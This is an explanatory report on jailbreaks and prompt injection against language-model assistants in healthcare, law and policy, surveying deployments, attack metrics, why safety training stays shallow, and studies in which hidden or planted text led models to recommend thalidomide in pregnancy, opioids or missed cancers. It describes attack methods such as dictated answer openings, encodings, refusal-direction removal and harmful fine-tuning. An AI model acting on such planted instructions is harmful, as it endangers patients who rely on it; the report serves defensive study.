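# Adaptive defences against jailbreaks in healthcare, law and public policy

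## What jailbreaks are and what makes a defence adaptive

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The companies that build such models train them to decline certain requests and add filters that block others. Safeguards are measures of this kind, whether inside the model or outside it. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Attackers keep devising new jailbreaks, and an adaptive defence changes in response or adjusts its strictness to the user, the request or the setting. Responsibility falls on both the provider, who builds the model, and the deployer (a hospital, law firm or ministry), who uses it.

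Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, is a deployer. In April 2026 it began offering patients PatientGPT, a chatbot built by the clinical AI company K Health (Palmer, *Hospitals roll out chatbots*, STAT, 2026). According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), the chatbot explains lab results in plain language, uses the patient's medical record to answer questions, flags possible drug interactions and helps schedule appointments. Hartford expects to have invited more than a million adults to use it by the end of 2026 (HealthTech, 2026).

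### The path of a message

When a patient on the weight-loss drug Mounjaro types a question about gut pain, the message first reaches the application, the ordinary software around the model. The application has the patient's login and can run the text through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks whether an exchange is harmful. It then places the message after a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's task and limits. According to HIT Consultant (2026), PatientGPT has two firm limits: it neither diagnoses nor prescribes.

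PatientGPT answers general questions from a large knowledge base, adding details from the patient's record where they matter. The reply about gut pain, for example, refers to the Mounjaro prescription. When patients describe their own symptoms, as they did about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing, the assistant switches to an intake mode whose questions draw on fixed clinical flowcharts.

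Documents also enter at this stage through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant material and inserts it into the model's input. Vanderbilt Health, which runs its own portal assistant on an OpenAI model, uses this method to supply its triage protocols and national nursing guidelines with every patient question. Safeguards at this stage control which documents may enter and mark them as reference material rather than instructions.

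The model then processes the system prompt, documents and message as one long text. The safeguard here is its safety training, which covers only some of the ways people can phrase a request. If the output calls for a booking, the application passes it to a tool, which is software that acts on other systems. A model that works in a loop, calling tools and taking in their results, is an agent. Permissions are the natural safeguard for tools. They set which tools the model may call, on whose record, and whether a person must confirm. Vanderbilt's assistant only drafts a message to the care team, and the patient can edit or discard the draft. Researchers have tested the tool stage least. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) surveyed earlier benchmarks and found that those with tool-using agents gave them clinicians' tasks, while those with simulated patients staged consultations.

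Before a reply reaches the patient, independent review agents compare it with clinical guidelines, according to HIT Consultant. Afterwards, another AI agent reviews every conversation, and clinicians read about 20 randomly chosen ones a day, Palmer reports.

### Three ways the path can fail

A patient who asks PatientGPT for a dosing plan it is supposed to withhold, and disguises the request as role-play, is attempting a jailbreak. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes jailbreaks among attacks by the system's primary user. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, has a wider definition that includes altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A hospital that uses a model through a provider's cloud service mostly needs to worry about jailbreaks typed into the model.

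The jailbreaker has a valid login and writes in the box meant for users, so the defence has to be based on content. Safety training and classifiers on the input and output work this way. Monitoring also lets the deployer suspend an account. Limits on tools help if the user wants the model to take an action, but they do little when the harm is in the text of the answer.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes, and these turn it against its user or operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. A hospital's equivalent would be a referral letter or an outside record. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data in a single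 stream, with no enforced boundary between them. (Usage varies: NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection by the user. Keeping the term for third parties makes it plain who wrote the offending words.)

Suspending the patient's account would be useless here, since the patient is often the victim. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness and emphasises deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces. He recommends reducing a model's privileges, when it processes text from some party, to that party's own. Under that rule, an assistant summarising a stranger's letter could not send records or cancel appointments.

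The third failure can occur without an attacker. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, and directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A classifier trained to spot malicious requests would not have prevented these errors, because the cases contained no such requests. Ordinary use can also degrade a system that starts out well. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran one query 100 times through a clinical retrieval system and found that its rate of hallucination, or unfounded content, rose from 5% with no prior conversation to 40% after ten exchanges.

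The remedies for error are clinical testing, checks against reliable sources, fixed flowcharts and expert review. A safety check alone is a poor substitute. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes guardrails that score each answer from a patient-facing model separately for safety and for hallucination. In a test on 200 items without the hallucination check, 42% of answers still had a high hallucination score, although only 1% had a high safety-risk score. With both checks, each figure was 0.5%. These scores are on the system's own scale, and the test did not involve attackers.

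Deployers do not always distinguish the three failures when they test. Hartford's first red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attempt to make the assistant fail, found a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios. Palmer lists the failures as under-triage, misdirected escalation and invented clinical context, so the figure probably measures error more than resistance to jailbreaks. Hartford did not specify the scenarios, so it is hard to conclude more.

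It is not always clear whether a failure counts as a jailbreak. In the ChatGPT Health test, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The user's words caused the failure, but nobody was trying to get past a safeguard. Safeguards can also fail without being provoked. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* records an explicitly suicidal conversation that did not trigger the chatbot's emergency protocol.

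### Counting attacks and refusals

Attack success rate is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. If testers try each of 100 harmful goals ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 20 goals, the rate is 5% by attempt and 20% by goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that the term's meaning varies across studies and even within them, and that sampling more answers can raise the rate per goal.

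If each independent jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts even though the attack has not improved. Capping the number of attempts is therefore a safeguard even if each attempt remains just as likely to succeed.

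Real attackers also learn between attempts. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated agents began with a plausible health question and rewrote it each turn based on the model's replies, until they got a violation or ran out of budget. The formula's assumption of independent attempts with fixed odds does not hold for such an attacker. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, is worse for the defender because whoever finds it does not have to start again for each request.

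A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. *RefusalBench* (2025) defines the false refusal rate as the proportion of answerable items that a model wrongly refuses. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 legitimate messages and 10 attacks, and its filter has a false refusal rate of 3%. Even if the filter stops every attack, 300 of the 310 messages it blocks are legitimate.

Published refusal rates vary widely. *HealMed* (2026) found that each of four models explicitly refused at most 0.44% of open-ended medical questions, while *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of items on five of eight benchmarks. The two studies used different models and questions, and definitions of refusal also vary across papers. *HealMed* counted only outright refusals with no substantive content,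 whereas the labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also count answers that look helpful but withhold the core information.

A single refusal rate can also obscure which stage blocked a message. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between blocks by the provider's input classifier, refusals written by the model and blocks by a filter on the finished output. A hospital needs to know which stage was responsible because it can rewrite its system prompt but usually cannot retrain the provider's classifier.

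Neither the attack success rate nor the rate of refusing benign instructions means much alone, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A deployer also cannot infer one rate from the other. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and on paired benign ones, and found no significant correlation between how often models carried out the harmful instructions and how often they refused the benign ones.

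### Two senses of "adaptive"

A fixed filter applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't change. The crudest version is a deny-list, which blocks messages containing known attack phrases. David C warns against relying on deny-lists because an attacker can endlessly rephrase the same attack.

A defence can be adaptive in the sense that people repair it after new attacks. MITRE describes a cycle in which attackers revise a prompt until it works and providers update their guardrails as new prompts appear. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and notes that its classifiers may change with feedback and experience. Repair is limited because somebody must first find and report the attack, and between updates the classifier is as fixed as a deny-list, though much harder to evade by rephrasing.

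In the other sense, a defence is adaptive because it treats different users or situations differently. PatientGPT's switch to flowcharts when symptoms come up is a modest example. *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that OpenAI restricts ChatGPT for Clinicians to holders of a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies American clinicians. The argument for such distinctions is that the same words can be proper from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic makes this argument about security testing, which can be legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and under what authorisation. It expected to block the riskier kinds of testing altogether for Fable 5 because it lacked good enough controls to limit access to known good actors.

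Because of that choice, the classifier blocks some benign or low-risk requests out of caution. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Either sort of adaptation can change the margin. A provider might widen it after a new attack, or narrow it for users whose credentials it has checked. The provider has to check them outside the conversation, because falsely claiming to be a professional is a familiar kind of jailbreak.

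A defence can be adaptive in either sense without the other. A provider could retrain a classifier every week but apply it in the same way to a surgeon and a teenager. A hospital could give its doctors looser settings than its patients and leave both unchanged for years.

### What makes a sector high-stakes

Three features of healthcare, law and public policy make failures more serious. First, the harm can be severe or irreversible, as for a patient with ketoacidosis who waits a day for an evaluation. Second, the people who rely on the answer often cannot check it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that model output is fluent and often indistinguishable from an expert's writing. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, notes that a model may fail to account for superseded laws or the hierarchy of courts, errors that a tenant without a lawyer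 would be unlikely to notice. Third, expert review helps, but the ACM Queue article warns of automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to trust a machine's output too readily.

The last feature is duty. Doctors and lawyers owe a duty of care to particular people, and officials exercise powers that citizens cannot avoid by choosing another provider. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital system, told Palmer that the risks are much higher for a health system than for a commercial chatbot. He doubted that a hospital that puts its brand on such a tool benefits from the same regulatory ambiguity as consumer products.

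Stakes vary within a sector and even within one assistant. A mistake in triage is more serious than one in rescheduling a check-up. Kumari, in *Explained*, relays Microsoft's advice to judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. Those consequences depend on what the model can reach. High stakes also make false refusals worse, since blocking a question about chest pain can do as much harm as answering it wrongly. When PatientGPT's intake points to an emergency, it stops answering questions but directs the patient to care.

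## Why safety training leaves gaps

The filters and flowcharts in a hospital's chatbot surround a model that already refuses many harmful requests. The provider trained the model in stages to refuse them, and according to the main explanations, jailbreaks work because of what those stages leave out.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. After this stage alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two such models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%.

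Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the provider assembles example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a written refusal, and adjusts the model's weights to make the example responses more probable. Training minimises the sum over positions t of −log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t of the example response, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before it.

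Preference training then teaches the model which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a reward score based on human judgements, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward score. It trains the model on a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, making the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was before this training.

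A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that if all the sampled answers to a difficult harmful prompt show the same behaviour, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The model may therefore learn least from the requests it handles worst.

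### Why refusals fail

Two of the standard explanations come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Newer models have replaced both, but later papers still use the explanations.

The first reason is that training objectives compete. Providers train one model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean ignoring an innocent-looking instruction. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing attacks with near-identical controls on GPT-4, using 32 harmful prompts. An attack that dictated how the answer should begin worked on 22% of the prompts, while a version with a neutral beginning worked on 6%. An attack that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, but on none when its rules were reversed. More data would not obviously help,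 because the conflict is in what training rewards. For example, the RLHF objective behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, included a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained model.

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Writing harmful requests in a common computer encoding worked on 34% of prompts with GPT-4. It worked on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model couldn't read the encoding. Even asking for a poem worked on 12% of prompts with both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On this account, a more capable model can be attacked in more ways, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported that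 compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can withstand individually, support the mismatched generalization explanation.

A third account, from 2024, concerns how the answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, began its response to 96.1% of harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. They then forced versions of Llama and Gemma without safety training to begin their answers with a refusal. With the most effective opening, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. A few opening words thus achieved most of the effect of safety training, because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

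Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed mainly over the first few tokens. When the opening of a harmful answer was already written, the chance that a safety-trained model would produce harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They suggest that it arises because people who write training examples rarely start answering a harmful question and then stop to refuse.

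In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason why safety training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. If the model gives each token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient that training uses to change the weights is smaller than C√(2ε) at those later tokens, where C is a constant that limits how fast the model's raw scores can change. When ε is tiny, the later tokens therefore have almost no effect on the weights. In the open models they measured, however, later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which shows no weakening, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

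Their experiments also complicate the 2024 account. A model can switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of refusal, so a longer refusal is not enough. The model lacks a way to recover at whatever point the text turns harmful.

Other recent work has looked for refusal inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, and one study in which a single neuron was enough to bypass it. Anyone who can edit the weights can easily break behaviour that depends on so few parts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers more hopeful evidence that the network contains the information needed to stop even when the model keeps writing a harmful answer. Its experiments took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and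 examined the model's internal state at that point. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to tell from that state whether it was harmful.

The explanations are compatible. A model may fail to refuse a disguised request because its safety training never covered that disguise, and if that training is also shallow, nothing stops the model once it has started to answer.

### Training methods meant to close the gaps

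A direct way to address shallow training is to train on harder starting points. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response begins harmfully and then returns to a refusal, which often made models more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged training instead. Over the first 128 tokens of harmful answers, this method's total suppression of unsafe text was about three times that of standard DPO, and most of the advantage persisted well past the opening. However, suppression of known harmful answers is only a proxy for resistance to new attacks.

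Adversarial training searches for the model's weak points during training. In the version by Lyu and colleagues, an inner step looks for the partial answer that the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and an outer step trains the model to go back to refusing from that point. Checking every partial answer is impractical, so they generate some at random and use the worst. The method improved resistance to the attack it was built around, but was only competitive with other defences against several other attacks.

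Adversarial training usually protects a model only against the kinds of attack covered by the search for training examples. Claude v1.3, an early example, had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But an attacker who could pick the best of 28 methods for each prompt succeeded on all 32 prompts.

A different approach changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record one layer's activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get a refusal direction, r. Adding r to the activations for a harmless prompt tends to make the model refuse, and removing r from the activations for a harmful prompt tends to stop it from refusing.

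Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write this direction, r, into the weights of a model that has lost some of its safety. Their edit changes a layer's output h to h + βr, with β = α·rᵀΠh, where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of h that is most active on known harmful prompts. β, and with it the push towards refusal, should be large for a harmful request and close to zero for an ordinary question.

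A preliminary test on a medical version of Llama-2 used a simpler edit, without Π. It cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%. For an attack that changes the sampling settings, the rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8%, but for a variant that kept the model's normal chat formatting, it rose slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Even the full method is vulnerable to a request disguised well enough to look harmless inside the network, which would produce a small β. This is another case of mismatched generalization. Anyone with access to the weights can also delete the refusal direction, so strengthening it in an open model gives limited protection.

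Training a model to assess a request before answering moves the safety decision out of the first words of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which targets attacks spread over several turns, trains the model to write an assessment, commit to a decision and then reply. The differences between the trained and untrained models are spread across the assessment instead of concentrated at the first token. But overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly. An attacker who misleads the model during its assessment may therefore still get a harmful answer.

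*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model to follow a written policy, which matters to sectors that have their own rules. A teacher model receives the policy with each request, and a student model learns to behave the same way without it, so a hospital that changed its policy would presumably have to retrain the student. The tests covered medical, legal and financial safety.

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weaker one will miss disguised requests that the model can understand. A model that reasons about its own input before answering meets this condition, which gives it an advantage over a small external filter. But this reasoning doesn't remove the pressure to be helpful, and training too hard against harmful answers makes the model refuse benign requests as well, which *Rethinking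 GRPO* calls a safety tax.

### Why the weakness persists in deployed models

Long conversations make the problem harder. The model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues, so the pull towards consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe within one answer probably operates across turns too. An attacker can steer a discussion of medication in small steps, none of which resembles the blunt requests common in safety training examples. The automated health testers described earlier work this way, rewriting their questions after each reply.

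Further training can also remove safety behaviour altogether. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that additional training on a single, fairly mild prompt reliably did this in 15 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In GPT-OSS-20B, safety weakened in every category of harm in the benchmark, though the prompt concerned only one. This was a deliberate attack, and Microsoft adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

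Hospitals and law firms that fine-tune a model on their own records can unintentionally weaken its safety training. Work on shallow alignment by Qi and colleagues in 2024 suggests why. They tracked a fine-tuning attack that used 100 harmful examples and found that the first few tokens of the model's responses changed most. Six updates to the weights raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on ordinary data changes the same weights, though less directly.

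Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless, general-purpose sets of instructions. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. The increase was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. The results also varied by chance. In one setup, the model complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending only on the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training.

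Evidence from sector data is more mixed. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the models that began with safety training, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered, out of 200, by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on healthcare data. His data included multiple-choice exam questions and contract clauses, while Fraser's team used general-purpose instructions and responses. The two studies also scored refusals differently. These differences could account for much of the gap between their results.

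*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found that the UltraMedical models became safer after medical tuning, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

Mixing safety examples into the new training data, the obvious fix, raised harmful compliance in Paramkusham's experiments by a further 9.6 points on average, and by as much as 45 points in single cases. He also found that his first scoring program had missed refusals containing curly apostrophes, which inflated one model's attack success rate several-fold.

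A deployer that fine-tunes should therefore treat the provider's safety results as results for a different model. It needs to repeat the tests on the exact version it will use, check by hand that the scoring works, and include attacks as well as plain requests. Before any repair, for example, the medical Llama-2 model that Chhabra and colleagues tested complied with none of the plain harmful requests but failed under automated attack 31% of the time. These tests are needed even if the provider screens the training data, because innocuous data can weaken safety training and still pass the screen. Supplying documents at the time of use, as Vanderbilt does with its triage protocols, avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights.

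### Whether a jailbroken model is less capable

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. If this loss were large and reliable, it would offer some protection, because attackers would end up with a less capable model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that demand a lot of reasoning. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the output, so the model had to reassemble the question and encode its answer while solving the problem.

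In May, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, also from Anthropic. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

On the same relative scale as the May results, the January results are losses of about 56% and 34%. Several differences explain most of the remaining gap. The May paper tested newer models, and stronger models are better at decoding a disguised request without losing track of the question. Its averages also include nine attacks that use no cipher, which lower capable models' scores very little, and benchmarks that mostly test recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on the benchmark that required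 the least reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

Cunningham and colleagues had expected this in the January paper, where they warned that the loss varied so much between attacks that someone could probably find one that caused less. The May paper reports a test of such an attack, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The loss was only 2% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

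These results may not generalise far, because all the models came from one company, the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and most of the 28 attacks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, the average loss was 40%. But a request for a withheld dosing plan looks more like recall than like that kind of task, so a hospital shouldn't count on a jailbroken assistant giving a useless answer.

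### Whether training could ever remove jailbreaks

The theoretical case that it could not needs only elementary probability. Treat the trained model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one with weight α and a safe one with weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α small. Now let an attacker write a prompt in which every sentence is k times as likely to come from the harmful source as from the safe one, with k greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, after n sentences the odds in favour of the harmful source are

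α / (1 − α) × kⁿ.

If α is one in a million and k is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences and roughly a thousand to one after 30. A smaller α only means the attacker needs a longer prompt. As long as α is above zero, some prompt will bring out the harmful behaviour.

The conclusion assumes that training reduces harmful behaviour without eliminating it. This fits current methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model that has already learned from harmful text, but it would not fit a model that never acquired the dangerous knowledge. The mixture is also an idealisation, because real models don't contain two separate sources. Training a model to recover from harmful text could push k towards 1, where extra sentences don't help the attacker. The attacker also needs room for a long prompt, and the argument proves only that a successful prompt exists, not that anyone could find it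 with reasonable effort.

Wei and colleagues argued less formally in 2023 that jailbreaks may be inherent in first training a model on broad data and then fine-tuning it for safety. They suggested that fully solving the problem of competing objectives might require bringing human values into pre-training. Their argument leaves open whether models built another way would do better.

Both arguments concern only the model, not the safeguards around it. Limiting the length of a conversation leaves an attacker less space for the attack, and a classifier that checks the answer before the patient sees it can block it even when the attacker's prompt has worked on the model.

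## Failures in healthcare and the safeguards they call for

A compromised medical assistant can harm the patient who relies on its answer, help a user harm somebody else, or reveal patients' records. Most of the medical attack studies concern harm to the patient. In these attacks, the patient usually does nothing wrong, and a third party has changed the model or what it reads.

### Hidden text in a patient's question

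Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated one such attack in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open in December 2025. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and chose for each a substance that an attacker might want the model to recommend. In five, the substance was red ginseng, for patients with conditions such as diabetes, cancer or rectal bleeding. In four, it was the opioid oxycodone, for coughs, headache or toothache. The other three involved thalidomide in pregnancy, methotrexate in pregnancy, and the opioid meperidine for a patient on an antidepressant that interacts dangerously with it.

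Five clinicians graded the harm in each scenario by its likely consequences, whether these were reversible, and whether regulators warn against the use. They rated ginseng for diabetes as moderate harm because it could delay proper care. They rated ginseng during cancer treatment and oxycodone for a cough as high harm, and oxycodone for a headache and the drugs dangerous in pregnancy as extremely high harm.

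Each dialogue had six turns. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added hidden text to the message. In the moderate and high-harm scenarios, the text used the patient's details to make an unsafe recommendation seem natural. In the extremely high-harm scenarios, it contained invented meta-analyses and guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

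The team ran every scenario three times on each of three lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without the hidden text. The attack worked in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), including every dialogue with the first two models. Claude 3 Haiku resisted six times, three of them in the thalidomide scenario. Four of the 108 control dialogues produced an unsafe recommendation. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the bad advice in 75 attacked dialogues (69.4%). The injection does not explain all of that persistence, because in the opioid scenarios 28% of the controls also contained the advice at that point, compared with half of the attacked dialogues.

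A follow-up in October 2025 tested three flagship models on the thalidomide scenario, with five runs each. It simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. None of them recommended it without the attack.

Providers have since replaced all six models, so these rates describe the models of 2025. Five runs of one scenario is also a very small sample, and even five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 48%. That rate would still be alarming for thalidomide in pregnancy, so the small sample weakens comparisons between the models more than it weakens the finding that they were vulnerable.

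The paper seems to have swapped two labels in its breakdown by harm level. It reports success in 33 of 36 extremely high-harm dialogues and 42 of 45 high-harm ones, but it lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, which makes 45 and 36 dialogues. Three of the six failed attacks involved thalidomide and three involved oxycodone for respiratory illness. Putting these failures in the right groups gives 42 of 45 for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 for high harm, so the headline figure for extremely high harm should be 93.3%, not 91.7%.

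A more serious objection is that an attacker who can run code in the patient's browser can change the answer on the screen as well as the question. No improvement to the model would prevent that. Changing the question has some advantages for the attacker, because the model then writes fluent advice tailored to the patient and often repeats it when the patient asks about safety. But the experiment is better evidence of how readily models act on planted text than of the danger from browser malware. Its results matter more for assistants that retrieve documents, where an attacker may control only one page.

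### Tampered models and doctored scans

An attack may also come from whoever supplies the assistant. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to corrupt an assistant. The first added malicious instructions to the prompt of a third-party application, where the user could not see them. The second fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, as someone might before passing it on. The attacks were meant to make the assistant discourage Covid-19 vaccination, prescribe a dangerous drug combination and order unnecessary scans. The team tested them on summaries of about 200 real hospital discharge notes.

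With the malicious prompt, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine to 6% of patients instead of 88%, and the drug combination to 61% instead of 1%. Fine-tuning on harmful answers produced rates of 20% and 60%. The tampered models did about as well as clean ones on medical exams, so a hospital that vets models by exam score would miss the tampering. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American licensing exam, the version trained to prescribe the dangerous combination scored 80.2%, and the clean version scored 80.8%.

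The prompt attack is weak evidence of how well models resist outsiders, because providers train models to follow the application's instructions. It does show how much a hospital depends on a vendor whose prompt it cannot read. The vaccine results also call for caution, because even before any attack, the models recommended vaccination to anywhere from 8% to 100% of patients, depending on the model.

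The fine-tuning attack became more effective as the share of harmful examples grew, and for some tasks it levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in just 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the fine-tuning result, because making harmful text somewhat more likely is a much smaller effect than reversing a model's advice to most patients.

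Yang and colleagues also tried rewording the input before it reached the model. This cut the success rate of the prompt attack by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and that of the fine-tuning attack by 43 and 17 points, respectively. When the attacker also used reworded prompts in the fine-tuning, the benefit shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

A third party can also attack a model through scans, which hospitals often receive from outside, sometimes on a disc. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy images and photographs of melanomas. In 594 attacks on four models, they planted an instruction to call the organ healthy, either in the accompanying text or in an image, where it could be too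 small or faint for a person to notice. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%, and the other two models also did much worse.

The team then told the models to behave ethically and, in a separate test, had a second copy of each model check the first answer for malicious content. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited. The ethical instruction reduced its rate of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The study used 18 images, all showing cancer, so it could not measure how often these safeguards would cause false alarms about healthy patients. The high miss rates without any attack also suggest that these general-purpose models were unfit to read scans alone.

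### Grading the harm

An overall success rate counts a mildly misleading answer the same as a lethal one. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) graded answers from 0 to 4 for clinical harm, drawing on existing scales for adverse events and medication errors. They tested seven general and six medical models, all open, on about 130 attacks, roughly half in the user's message and half in a retrieved document.

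When given poisoned documents, Qwen-2.5-32B produced answers that were at least moderately harmful (grade 2 or above) in 59.4% of cases, but severely harmful (grade 3 or above) in only 1.6%. The rates for the medical model MMed-Llama-3-8B were 92.2% and 64.1%. A hospital that compared the models only on answers of at least moderate harm would badly underestimate the difference between them.

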